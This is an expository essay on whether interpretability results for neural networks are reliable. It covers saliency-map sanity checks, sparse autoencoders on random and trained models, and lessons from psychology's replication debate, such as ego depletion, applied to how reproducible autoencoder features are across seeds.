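A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most when a network classified an image. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so researchers proposed many refinements. Guided Backpropagation, for example, modifies the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. Several of these methods produced similar pictures with clear outlines of the object, and people found them convincing.

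Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the methods on Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and made new maps of the same photographs after each stage. One photograph showed a junco, a small bird. After the last stage, the network had lost everything it had learned about juncos, so a map of which pixels mattered for recognising one should have changed completely.

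Plain gradient maps did change, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over an image). The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed much the same. Maps from Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the image by an average of gradients, lost their pattern of positive and negative values almost at once, but the bird was still recognisable. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. For an image of a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

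The maps looked right because they depended more on the image than on the network. If you multiply an image by random noise, the object usually remains visible. Convolution has a similar effect even with random filters, because the same units are active throughout a plain area and different ones are active at an edge. Adebayo's team also ran an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, and its output was strikingly similar to some of the maps.

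Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that seven of eight related methods, at least in their usual versions, ignore the later layers of a network. These methods start from the class to explain and pass a score called relevance back through the layers to the pixels. In three of them, the map is

$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$$

where $v$ picks out the class, and each table $Z_l$ shares out the relevance of every unit in one layer among the units below. All three methods count only positive contributions, so the tables contain no negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such tables approaches the form $c\gamma^T$, in which every column is a multiple of the same list $c$. Whatever $v$ is, the map is then $c$ multiplied by a single number. That number disappears when the map is rescaled for display, apart perhaps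 from its sign.

For example, suppose each layer has two units, A and B. In every layer, A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. If A and B in the top layer stand for two classes, their maps one layer down are different, at (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). Four layers down they are nearly the same, at (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433). Each layer mixes the relevance it receives, and later layers can't undo the mixing without negative numbers.

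The experiments agreed with the theory. For one photograph, the map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, was the exception among the eight methods. When the team removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also became insensitive to the class, as the theory predicted.

The three methods were the same rule under different names, so someone who tried them all and got the same picture might well have mistaken the agreement for confirmation. The usual test images also helped hide the problem, because most contain only one object, and a map that ignores the class still marks the right thing. Such a map can even be good enough in practice. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local details are informative and nothing in the image points to another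 answer.

The null test has had critics. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the 2018 code that kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers, though their own tests confirmed that these maps ignore the later layers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network and its maps looked different on a random network. Both results can be true, because a network that only has to name shapes may filter out digits in its early layers, and a method that ignores the later layers could still show this filtering.

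The result also depends on how similar two maps have to be before we call them the same. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate systems with Integrated Gradients, compared the maps from five random networks with one another and with the trained network's map. The random networks' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's, so the method passed. Without the comparison among random networks, the correlation between their maps and the trained network's would have been hard to interpret.

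### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders. They fitted autoencoders to trained Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to several random versions of each. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other weights, and in another they used the weights Pythia had before training. They also included a control that ought to fail, a trained model in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

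A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. The scores for the random models were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Two measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations followed broadly the same pattern. Another common measure is how much the model's predictions worsen when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. It makes no sense here because a random model's predictions are already bad.

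The measure that did separate them was how many different tokens activate a feature. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

This entropy is zero for a feature that is active on only one token, and higher for a feature whose activity is spread over many. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise with depth, which suggests that many of their features stood for only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes replies from other researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring procedure.

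Heap and colleagues offered two explanations for why random models give such readable features. The first is that text may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to detect, and random layers may preserve it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is still a sum of a few directions. The second is that random layers may create sparse structure that the input lacked. In small simulations, a random network's outputs were about equally sparse whether or not its inputs were. The team found some evidence for both explanations and did not choose between them. If the first is correct, the autoencoder describes real structure in the text rather than something the model learned.

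The result casts doubt mostly on later work, in which researchers took a score that was informative on small models and relied on it for large ones. It is less damaging to the two papers of 2023. Bricken and colleagues had compared their one-layer model with a random one, and their interpretability scores differed between the two. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model, one of the two that Cunningham's team had used. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew.

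Several studies in 2026 randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of it at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. The version that came closest to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72) let its directions move, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That limit leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in that model. With fully frozen directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. But on a test that picks the single best feature for a concept, even fully frozen directions matched trained ones at 0.70, probably because some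 of the tens of thousands of features will fit any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders as such.

A null test can also leave a finding intact but change what it is evidence for. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder to detect the traces that fine-tuning (further training on example answers) leaves in a model's activations. The effect was 15.9 standard deviations from what different seeds would produce, and 16.4 when random directions replaced the autoencoder's. The traces therefore appear to be real, but they aren't evidence that the autoencoder's features are real. This check used only one set of random directions, however.

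*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using images in which people had labelled the concepts. Only the paper's own matching scores and one other score clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the other two. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores on a random model, in this case GPT-2, but the random model's features did not recur when the autoencoder's seed changed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in the structure of scoring data that can inflate a score. Two groups that use the same scoring data could therefore agree only because of these shortcuts.

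### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that random networks are only part of the problem. It distinguishes four ways an interpretation can fail, and each would affect agreement between groups differently.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Likely effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | the result varies with the seed, data or settings, or the analysis omits a correction | groups disagree, unless they share the data or the omission |
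| Misspecification | even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | groups agree on a poor description because they all permit only that kind |
| Non-identifiability | incompatible explanations fit equally well | groups agree or disagree for arbitrary reasons |
| Mismatch | the measurement doesn't bear on the claim | groups agree on the measurement and draw the same unsupported conclusion |

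The random-BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. The estimation error arises because the experimenters, besides fitting probes, correlated many combinations of activations with the reviews' sentiment and deliberately left out the correction that the salmon study had lacked. The mismatch is taking a probe's success as a sign that the network computes sentiment. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null tests catch many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and traces it to two sources.

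One source of shared error is underspecification, which mainly affects probes, saliency maps and autoencoders. These methods fit a description to data, and many descriptions may fit equally well. Allowing fewer kinds of description helps. The other source is overdetermination, which mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. A network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. More careful fitting won't identify one pathway as the one that matters, because all of them matter. The remedy is to vary the interventions more.

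The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off $B$ finds that the output is still always right, and concludes that $A$ alone produces it. Switching off $A$ would have supported the same conclusion about $B$. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the explanation with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both.

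Suppose two groups study this network with software that tries to delete components in reverse alphabetical order. Both will report $A$, but they agree because their software shares a convention, so their agreement is no evidence against $B$. If one group's software uses alphabetical order instead, that group will report $B$, and the two groups will seem to contradict each other even though each explanation passes its group's test. Non-identifiability therefore weakens the evidence from both agreement and disagreement. The sparsity penalty that autoencoders share may act as the same kind of convention.

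Each group can check for this by running the other's explanation through its own test. If both explanations pass both tests, the groups need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. That intervention is obvious in the example, but nobody knows a general way to find one in a large network, where a backup pathway may be active only on some inputs.

### What passing a null test does not show

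If a method gives clearly different results on trained and random networks, its output depends on training, but it may still describe what the network does badly. Integrated Gradients is sensitive to the later layers, so it doesn't have the fault that Sixt and colleagues proved. But they also cite a test in which researchers removed the pixels that a method ranked highest and retrained the network. Integrated Gradients did as badly as Guided Backpropagation, and worse than a random ranking.

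The explanation with only $A$ would probably pass as well, even though it leaves out half of the mechanism. It would easily beat random networks, because few of them would happen to contain a component that copies the input and fixes the output. A pass on average scores is also weak evidence about any one feature, because a dictionary can beat its random counterpart and still contain many features that reflect single tokens.

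Randomizing a network's weights also removes everything it learned, including the quirks of its training data. Both autoencoder papers of 2023 used models trained on the Pile. If a feature appeared in both papers only because of some oddity in that dataset, it would be absent from a random network, and the method would pass the random-weights test. Researchers would need to try the method on a model trained on different text to expose that error.

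## What psychology's dispute over replication teaches

For more than a decade, psychologists have argued about how much to change when they repeat a study. Repeating an autoencoder study on a model trained on different text, for example, would be a replication with one deliberate change. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, trace the argument to three events: an eminent Dutch researcher confessed to inventing data, a leading journal published apparent evidence that future events can influence people's present responses, and a team questioned a famous experiment after failing to reproduce it. Psychologists agreed that they should replicate more but disagreed about how. Their dispute bears on simultaneous discovery because two groups that reach the same finding by different procedures have, in effect, repeated each other's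 work with changes.

### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication repeats a study using its original procedure. Nobody can keep everything the same, so Zwaan, Etz and colleagues (2017), in *Making Replication Mainstream*, require a direct replication to keep only the elements that researchers currently believe are necessary for the effect. If there is no reason to expect students in Michigan and Florida to differ, repeating a Michigan study in Florida still counts.

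A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a procedure that differs in ways that might matter. To test whether frustration makes people aggressive, one lab might give people an unsolvable puzzle and count their insults, while another might keep people waiting and measure how harshly they grade a stranger's essay. Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, describe what each kind of replication can teach, roughly as follows.

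| | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the original result was probably not luck, but it may still come from a fault in the procedure | the original result becomes doubtful, unless some unnoticed difference matters |
| Conceptual | the idea probably does not depend on one procedure | the idea may be wrong, or the new procedure may be a poor test of it |

A direct replication mainly rules out chance and, if a different laboratory does it, mistakes or fraud in the original laboratory. A conceptual replication can also rule out a quirk of the original procedure, but only if it succeeds, and most of the dispute is about what happens when it fails.

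### Failures that nobody counts

Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, answered colleagues who thought that psychology was safe because conceptual replications were common. They argued that these replications can mislead when researchers habitually publish only positive results. Suppose ten groups try to confirm a published effect that doesn't exist, each with a different procedure. One group gets a positive result by luck and publishes it. Each of the others decides that it chose a poor procedure and moves on. Readers then see the original result confirmed by a different procedure, which looks more impressive than an exact repetition would. As more groups try, an effect that doesn't exist can gather a large and varied literature.

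If those groups had all used the original procedure, they could have reported definitely that it doesn't give the result. This is roughly what happened with cold fusion, which Pashler and Harris also discuss. After two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory cell, many other laboratories tried to do the same thing.

Earp and Trafimow quote other researchers who say there is no such thing as a "conceptual failure to replicate". Honest scientists can dismiss failed replications without noticing that they are doing it. Mitchell (2014), a critic of the replication movement, wrote that the best explanation of any failed experiment had always been that "I mucked something up along the way". That is a sensible assumption for someone learning a technique, but a researcher who always makes it will never find out that an effect is false.

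Simons (2014) concluded in *The Value of Direct Replication* that direct replication by several laboratories is the only way to verify that an effect is reliable. If an effect is real, any competent researcher who uses the same procedure and enough participants should find it.

Earp and Trafimow use arithmetic to show why failed direct replications can add up. They imagine an admirer of the original researcher who thinks the finding is 50 times as likely to be true as false. Each failed replication multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is well below 1 for a careful direct replication because such a study would seldom fail if the finding were true. In their example, ten failures with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8 reduce the odds from 50 to 0.54, so even the admirer should now think the finding slightly more likely to be false than true. For a conceptual replication that could easily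 fail whether or not the finding is true, the ratio might be 0.95. Ten of those failures would leave the odds at about 30, even if all ten were published.

### Flaws that every repetition copies

Crandall and Sherman, in the opposing camp, had good examples too. The best is a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Brehm asked people to rate some household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to go up and the rejected one's down, as if people were justifying their choice to themselves. Other researchers repeated this for decades, even with monkeys, and kept finding the same pattern.

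In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in the design. Participants choose which item to take, so the choice also reveals what they already preferred. Suppose someone's real liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a radio, but ratings are imprecise and they first rate both 5.5. This person will probably choose the toaster, and the new ratings will on average be 6 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1 although choosing didn't change how much they like either item. Every direct replication had this flaw, so the long run of successes was very weak evidence for the theory.

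Something similar happened with the "risky shift". In 1961 James Stoner found that people supported riskier choices after discussing them in a group, and dozens of psychologists spent a decade studying the effect. Many of them used Stoner's stories, which happened to favour risk. With different material, a group that starts cautious becomes more cautious. Moscovici and Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the general effect is polarisation, in which discussion makes a group more extreme in whichever direction it already leans.

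Sceptics also tend to find evidence from a new method more persuasive than repeated use of the old one. In the 1670s Ole Rømer inferred from the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light has a finite speed. He repeated the observations for years without convincing Giovanni Cassini, who directed the Paris Observatory. James Bradley settled the matter only in 1729, when he got a similar speed from the way the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars.

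Stroebe and Strack (2014) went further in *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, arguing that repeating a procedure may not repeat the test. Psychological theories are about constructs, such as embarrassment or frustration, and a procedure is only a way of producing one. In a 1959 experiment, women had to read obscene words aloud as an embarrassing initiation into a group. Today's students might find that funny, in which case the same procedure would no longer test a theory about embarrassment. Stroebe and Strack make an exception for drugs and other treatments, because there the question is whether the particular treatment works.

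They used the argument to defend a well-known study in which students walked more slowly down a corridor after seeing words associated with old age. A Belgian team had repeated it, timing the walkers with laser beams instead of stopwatches, and found no effect. Stroebe and Strack replied that the French translations may have had different associations, or that Belgians may no longer think of old people as slow.

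They may be right about Belgium. But this is the kind of explanation Pashler and Harris complained about, now applied to a direct replication, and it could excuse almost any failure. Stroebe and Strack do say how to test it, by checking separately whether the words bring slowness to mind. Crandall and Sherman likewise say that anyone who blames a failure on an unnoticed difference should test that difference. They also want journals to publish failed conceptual replications. To make these failures harder to dismiss, researchers should first check that the new procedure produces the intended state.

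The two camps disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggested. Zwaan (2013) writes in *How valid are our replication attempts* that, while preparing a direct replication, he and his colleagues agreed they would learn more from it about the original finding than about the theory behind it.

### Ego depletion

In the late 1990s, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists call the resulting drop in performance ego depletion. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier version, and then both groups do a second task that also requires self-control.

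Researchers tried this in many ways. People suppressed their emotions, resisted tempting food or controlled their attention, and afterwards they gave up sooner, drank more alcohol or were more likely to smoke, according to the review *Is ego depletion real?* In 2010 a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, pooled 198 tests from 83 studies (*Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010)). It measured the effect by

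$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{control}} - \bar{x}_{\text{depleted}}}{s}$$

which is the difference between the groups' average scores on the second task, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The result was 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, the average depleted person did worse than about 73% of the control group. This looked like conceptual replication at its best, with many laboratories, tasks and measures all pointing the same way.

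In 2013 Carter and McCullough applied statistical tests for publication bias to the same data and argued that the effect might be much smaller. Members of the 2010 team disputed this in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as 'too incredible'*, but Carter and McCullough's challenge led to a direct test. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories followed a plan fixed in advance and tested 2,141 people with one standard pair of tasks. They found a $d$ of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The earlier study that supplied the tasks had found 0.69, according to Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*.

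Each laboratory tested about 93 people on average. If those people were split into two equal groups, a true effect of 0.62 should have been statistically significant in about 19 of the 23 laboratories. Hardly any found a significant effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who led the replication, had also worked on the 2010 meta-analysis, so the challenge came from insiders.

Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs replied that the task was badly chosen, since researchers had used it less than older versions. Discover's writer doubted that they would have questioned the task if the results had been positive. That suspicion seems fair, though it doesn't refute them, because a task can fail to use up self-control. But the case for ego depletion had relied on many different tasks being interchangeable. If a task is judged badly chosen only when it fails to give a positive result, no result can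 count against the theory. The defenders needed a way to recognise a good task before seeing the data.

*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) used a different pair of tasks, which had recently produced a medium-sized effect in another experiment. Participants first did a Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words that spell other colours, and then had to look away from a sudden signal on a screen. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, $d$ was 0.10, or 0.16 after the researchers excluded people who might have been responding at random. The effect was statistically significant, so ego depletion may exist. The result is also compatible with the 2016 one, whose interval includes 0.10, and neither project supports an effect close to 0.62.

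An experiment with two equal groups needs about 80 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, and more than 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. If the true effect is that small, most small studies should have failed to find it, so selection probably explains much of the positive literature.

Unpublished failures are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If ego depletion did not exist, an honestly conducted test would come out significantly positive about one time in forty, so 198 such results would take nearly 8,000 tests. The number needed is actually lower, because some of the published tests were not significant and many came from the same studies, and flexible analysis lowers it further. In a survey that Earp and Trafimow describe, 72% of psychologists admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and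 67% to selectively reporting studies that "worked". These habits raise the chance of a false positive whatever task a laboratory uses, so even the wide variety of tasks did not remove this shared cause of error.

### Doubts about the choice itself

Feest (2019) argues in *Why Replication Is Overrated* that researchers often don't know what they are measuring, and that both camps overlook this harder problem. In 1993 a study suggested that listening to Mozart improves spatial reasoning. Suppose an experiment tests this with a fast Mozart piece in a major key and finds an improvement. The cause might be Mozart, the speed or the key. Repeating the experiment with the same piece can establish that there is an effect, but not which of these caused it.

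A conceptual replication has the same problem. A researcher who switches to another piece by Mozart assumes that the composer matters. If the new piece is slow and in a minor key and the effect disappears, the Mozart effect may have failed to replicate, or there may only ever have been an effect of cheerful music. Feest concludes that researchers should put more effort into finding errors of this kind, and that "exploration" describes such work better than "replication". Attempts to replicate the Mozart effect failed, but the debate that followed was largely about how to choose and interpret the music and the tests.

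Feest is right that neither kind of replication gives the answer automatically, though the paper's title overstates the case. An ordinary experiment that plays slow Mozart to one group and fast Mozart to another would help to separate the explanations. That experiment is worth running only if the original effect is more than luck, which a direct replication can check first.

The philosopher Edouard Machery wants to drop the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), he argues that a replication draws a new sample of the parts of an experiment that the researchers treat as random, and that its only function is to show whether the experiment is reliable. A part is random in this sense if the particular examples stand for a larger population, as participants usually do. If the words in a memory test stand for words in general, repeating the test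 with new words is a replication. If the researchers change something they had treated as fixed, such as how they measure memory, they are running a different experiment. Machery therefore considers the notion of conceptual replication confused and the dispute over which kind is better misguided.

Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery's resampling account differs little from existing accounts, which classify replications by their function, and that it is too restrictive about the general conclusions people can draw from replications. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, calls it a misleading "semantic shift" and maintains that the old distinction has a real basis. The critics have a point, because renaming conceptual replications doesn't remove the need for them. The flaw in Brehm's work would have gone unnoticed for longer if everyone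 had been content with reliability. But Machery's question about what a study samples is useful, because to answer it, researchers must say how general their claim is.

Zwaan and colleagues take a more moderate position. They defend direct replication as a routine part of psychology and would rename conceptual replications "extensions" or "alternative tests", so that people stop arguing about whether a changed study has "replicated" anything. They also accept that no single study can check for chance, fraud and artefacts while also testing a theory in a new way. On this view, researchers need both kinds of study and should usually start with direct replication, because there is little to extend if an effect doesn't recur under the original procedure.

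Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, reject the common definition of replication as repeating a study's procedure, which they call "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". They propose that a study is a replication of an earlier claim only if every possible outcome would count as evidence about that claim. A study doesn't qualify if its authors would have published a success as support but dismissed a failure as a bad test.

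### Simultaneous discovery as unplanned replication

When groups make the same discovery at about the same time using different procedures, they have run something like unplanned conceptual replications of one another's work. The autoencoder teams did roughly this in 2023, using different models, activations and encoders. Their shared finding is therefore unlikely to depend on any of those details, which is the main advantage of a conceptual replication.

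It also has the main weakness, in a more severe form. If Cunningham's team had found nothing readable in the residual stream, it could reasonably have blamed the residual stream, the tied weights or a badly chosen sparsity penalty. Nobody would have called this a failure to replicate the Anthropic paper, which did not exist yet. A journal can invite psychologists to submit failed replications of a known experiment, but it can't invite failures to converge on a result nobody has published, because the groups that fail don't know that their attempts are relevant. Two successes out of an unknown number of attempts may therefore be very weak evidence, as the earlier calculation for silent failures showed.

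Nosek and Errington's definition lets us judge such cases by asking whether the second group would have published the opposite result, and whether other researchers would have taken it as evidence against the claim. If the answer to either question is no, the agreement should count for less than a planned replication, however different the procedures were. A group that announced its test beforehand, or that regularly publishes negative results, deserves more credit than one that has published only successes.

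Unlike the psychologists who followed up ego depletion, groups that make the same discovery simultaneously don't know each other's results. But this advantage is small if both groups hope for the same result from the start. The 2023 teams both wanted readable features, and both could adjust their settings until they got them.

After people notice a convergence, the two groups can still run the direct test that was missing. Each group can commit to reporting the result, whatever it is, and then run the other's procedure unchanged. If both procedures work for both groups, the agreement no longer depends on two results that were selected because they succeeded.

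### What changes when the subject is a network

Psychologists can't return a person to the state they were in before an experiment. As Zwaan and colleagues point out, someone who has taken part in an experiment now knows about it, and new participants differ from the old ones in ways that nobody can list. A trained network is a file of numbers, so two groups with the same file can give it the same input and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Stroebe and Strack's worry about words that have different associations in Belgium doesn't arise if both groups use the same weights and prompts.

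This makes it much easier to test an excuse for a failed replication. If one group finds an effect and another doesn't, they can start from identical set-ups and change the layer, the prompts or the code one at a time until the effect disappears. Psychologists needed 23 laboratories to test a single pair of tasks for ego depletion, whereas one researcher can often try dozens of variations on a small language model. Researchers who attribute a failure to a slightly different procedure should therefore test whether the difference matters. Outsiders can't run these tests on a model whose weights a company keeps private, and running a very large model is expensive for everyone.

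Some replications also provide almost no evidence because they copy the original too exactly. The same code with the same weights, data and seed will produce the same output whether or not the method works, so matching the original result rules out little more than a misreported number. To find out whether a result was luck, researchers have to draw a new sample, and Machery's question about what a study samples helps them decide what to sample. For a claim about how one model handles antonyms, new antonyms may be enough. If the claim is about language models in general, a study of one model has a sample of one, however many million tokens it used, and a replication needs more models.

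Feest's problem remains even when a replication is exact. Two groups could agree on which neuron responds to the male doctors in the earlier example and still not know whether it stands for "doctor" or "male". To find out, they need to test it on female doctors and on men in other jobs.

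## Replicating interpretability results both ways

A direct replication of an interpretability result can proceed in stages, each of which rules out a different way for the result to be wrong:

1. Get the same language model, data, code and metric, and decide in advance how close a match will count as success.
2. Run everything with the original seed, to check the published numbers.
3. Change the seed several times and keep everything else the same. If the result comes and goes, the first run may have been lucky.
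4. Have another team write its own code from the paper. If the result disappears now, it may have depended on a bug or on a choice that the paper doesn't mention.

The third stage should come before the fourth, because a second team's failure is hard to interpret if nobody knows how much the result varies between seeds. An early replication of Anthropic's autoencoder followed a different order and ran into a problem that none of the stages would have caught.

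### Nanda's replication

Shortly after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, Neel Nanda (2023) tried its method on a public one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He wrote his own code, with some advice from Anthropic's team about shuffling the data, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features in about 12 hours on one graphics card. His language model had four times as many neurons as Anthropic's and was trained on different text, so the team, the model and the data all differed from the original. The main result still held. After he set aside features that were almost never active, six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case. That is a small sample, and Nanda judged it himself. He also reported a bug that let the decoder's directions drift from unit length.

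About 60% of the features in Nanda's autoencoder were rare, meaning they were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. The figure was roughly 7% in the Anthropic autoencoder he compared it with. The rare features didn't seem to mean anything, yet their encoder directions were almost identical. Nearly all had a cosine above 0.95 with their average direction, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. When Nanda trained a second autoencoder with another seed, its rare features had almost the same average direction, with a cosine of 0.96. He guessed that the direction reflected something true, since an accident of training was unlikely to happen twice, but he couldn't find out what it represented.

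Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered a more mundane explanation. Under the sparsity penalty, a feature that never becomes useful loses its weights on most neurons. But a few neurons are weakly active on nearly all text, and because the autoencoder subtracted a fixed list of numbers from the activations before encoding them, those neurons supplied a nearly constant input. Training can switch off a failing feature by giving it weights of the opposite sign to that input. This happens to all the failing features, so they end up pointing in the same direction.

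If this is right, the direction recurred because both runs used the same language model, penalty and subtraction, and more runs with new seeds would not have exposed the problem. Nanda later trained autoencoders on a two-layer model, using the MLP's output instead of its neurons, and found few rare features of this kind. He changed both the model and the activations, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

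### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, carried out the third stage systematically. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP of a small Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Because an autoencoder's features come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair features one-to-one across the two runs, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

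By this definition, the two runs shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run. On Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of 131,000 features, two runs shared 30%. The overlap was smaller for wider autoencoders and grew with longer training. It was also larger for autoencoders that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty than for those that used TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations for each input. These percentages are not very precise, since an earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, gave 53% for what looks like the same Pythia set-up.

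An unshared feature can still be easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature's partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. A team that trained only the first autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed.

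Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a much more encouraging number, using a score that averages over all the pairs. If $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions from two runs with $n$ features each, and $M$ is a way of pairing them one to one, the score is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

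The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine. Two identical dictionaries score 1 even if their features are in a different order. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features scored about 0.80 on the same Pythia model.

This doesn't mean that the runs shared 80% of their features. If 60% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had one of 0.5, the score would be 0.79, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a narrower autoencoder, compared only the decoders, and chose the settings that gave the highest score. Still, some of the difference is probably real, because 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

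Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than the standard kind, which uses ReLU and a penalty, partly because the standard kind had more rarely active features, which lowered its average. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which compared 96 TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with other kinds. In that comparison, features from ReLU autoencoders recurred far more reliably, but those autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. A ranking of methods by consistency therefore depends on the score and on what else the researcher holds fixed.

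Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also warned, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, that settings can affect how many features match across runs. With $k$ at 64, about 64% of features in one run had a match in both of the others. With $k$ at 256, only 3% did, and most features were hardly ever active.

| Study | Language model | Features | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
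| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 32,768 | 2 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 2 | 30% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million | 16,384 | 3 | average cosine about 0.80 |
| *Unstable Features* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 96 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million | 8,192 | 3 | 64% in both other runs |

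Most of these studies also used the same data in the same order for every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match. Features found by two separate teams would probably match less well.

### A useful description or a fault in training

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, but shouldn't be expected to list the features a model truly uses. The training loss has many low points, and different seeds lead to different ones. On this reading, two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently without either being wrong.

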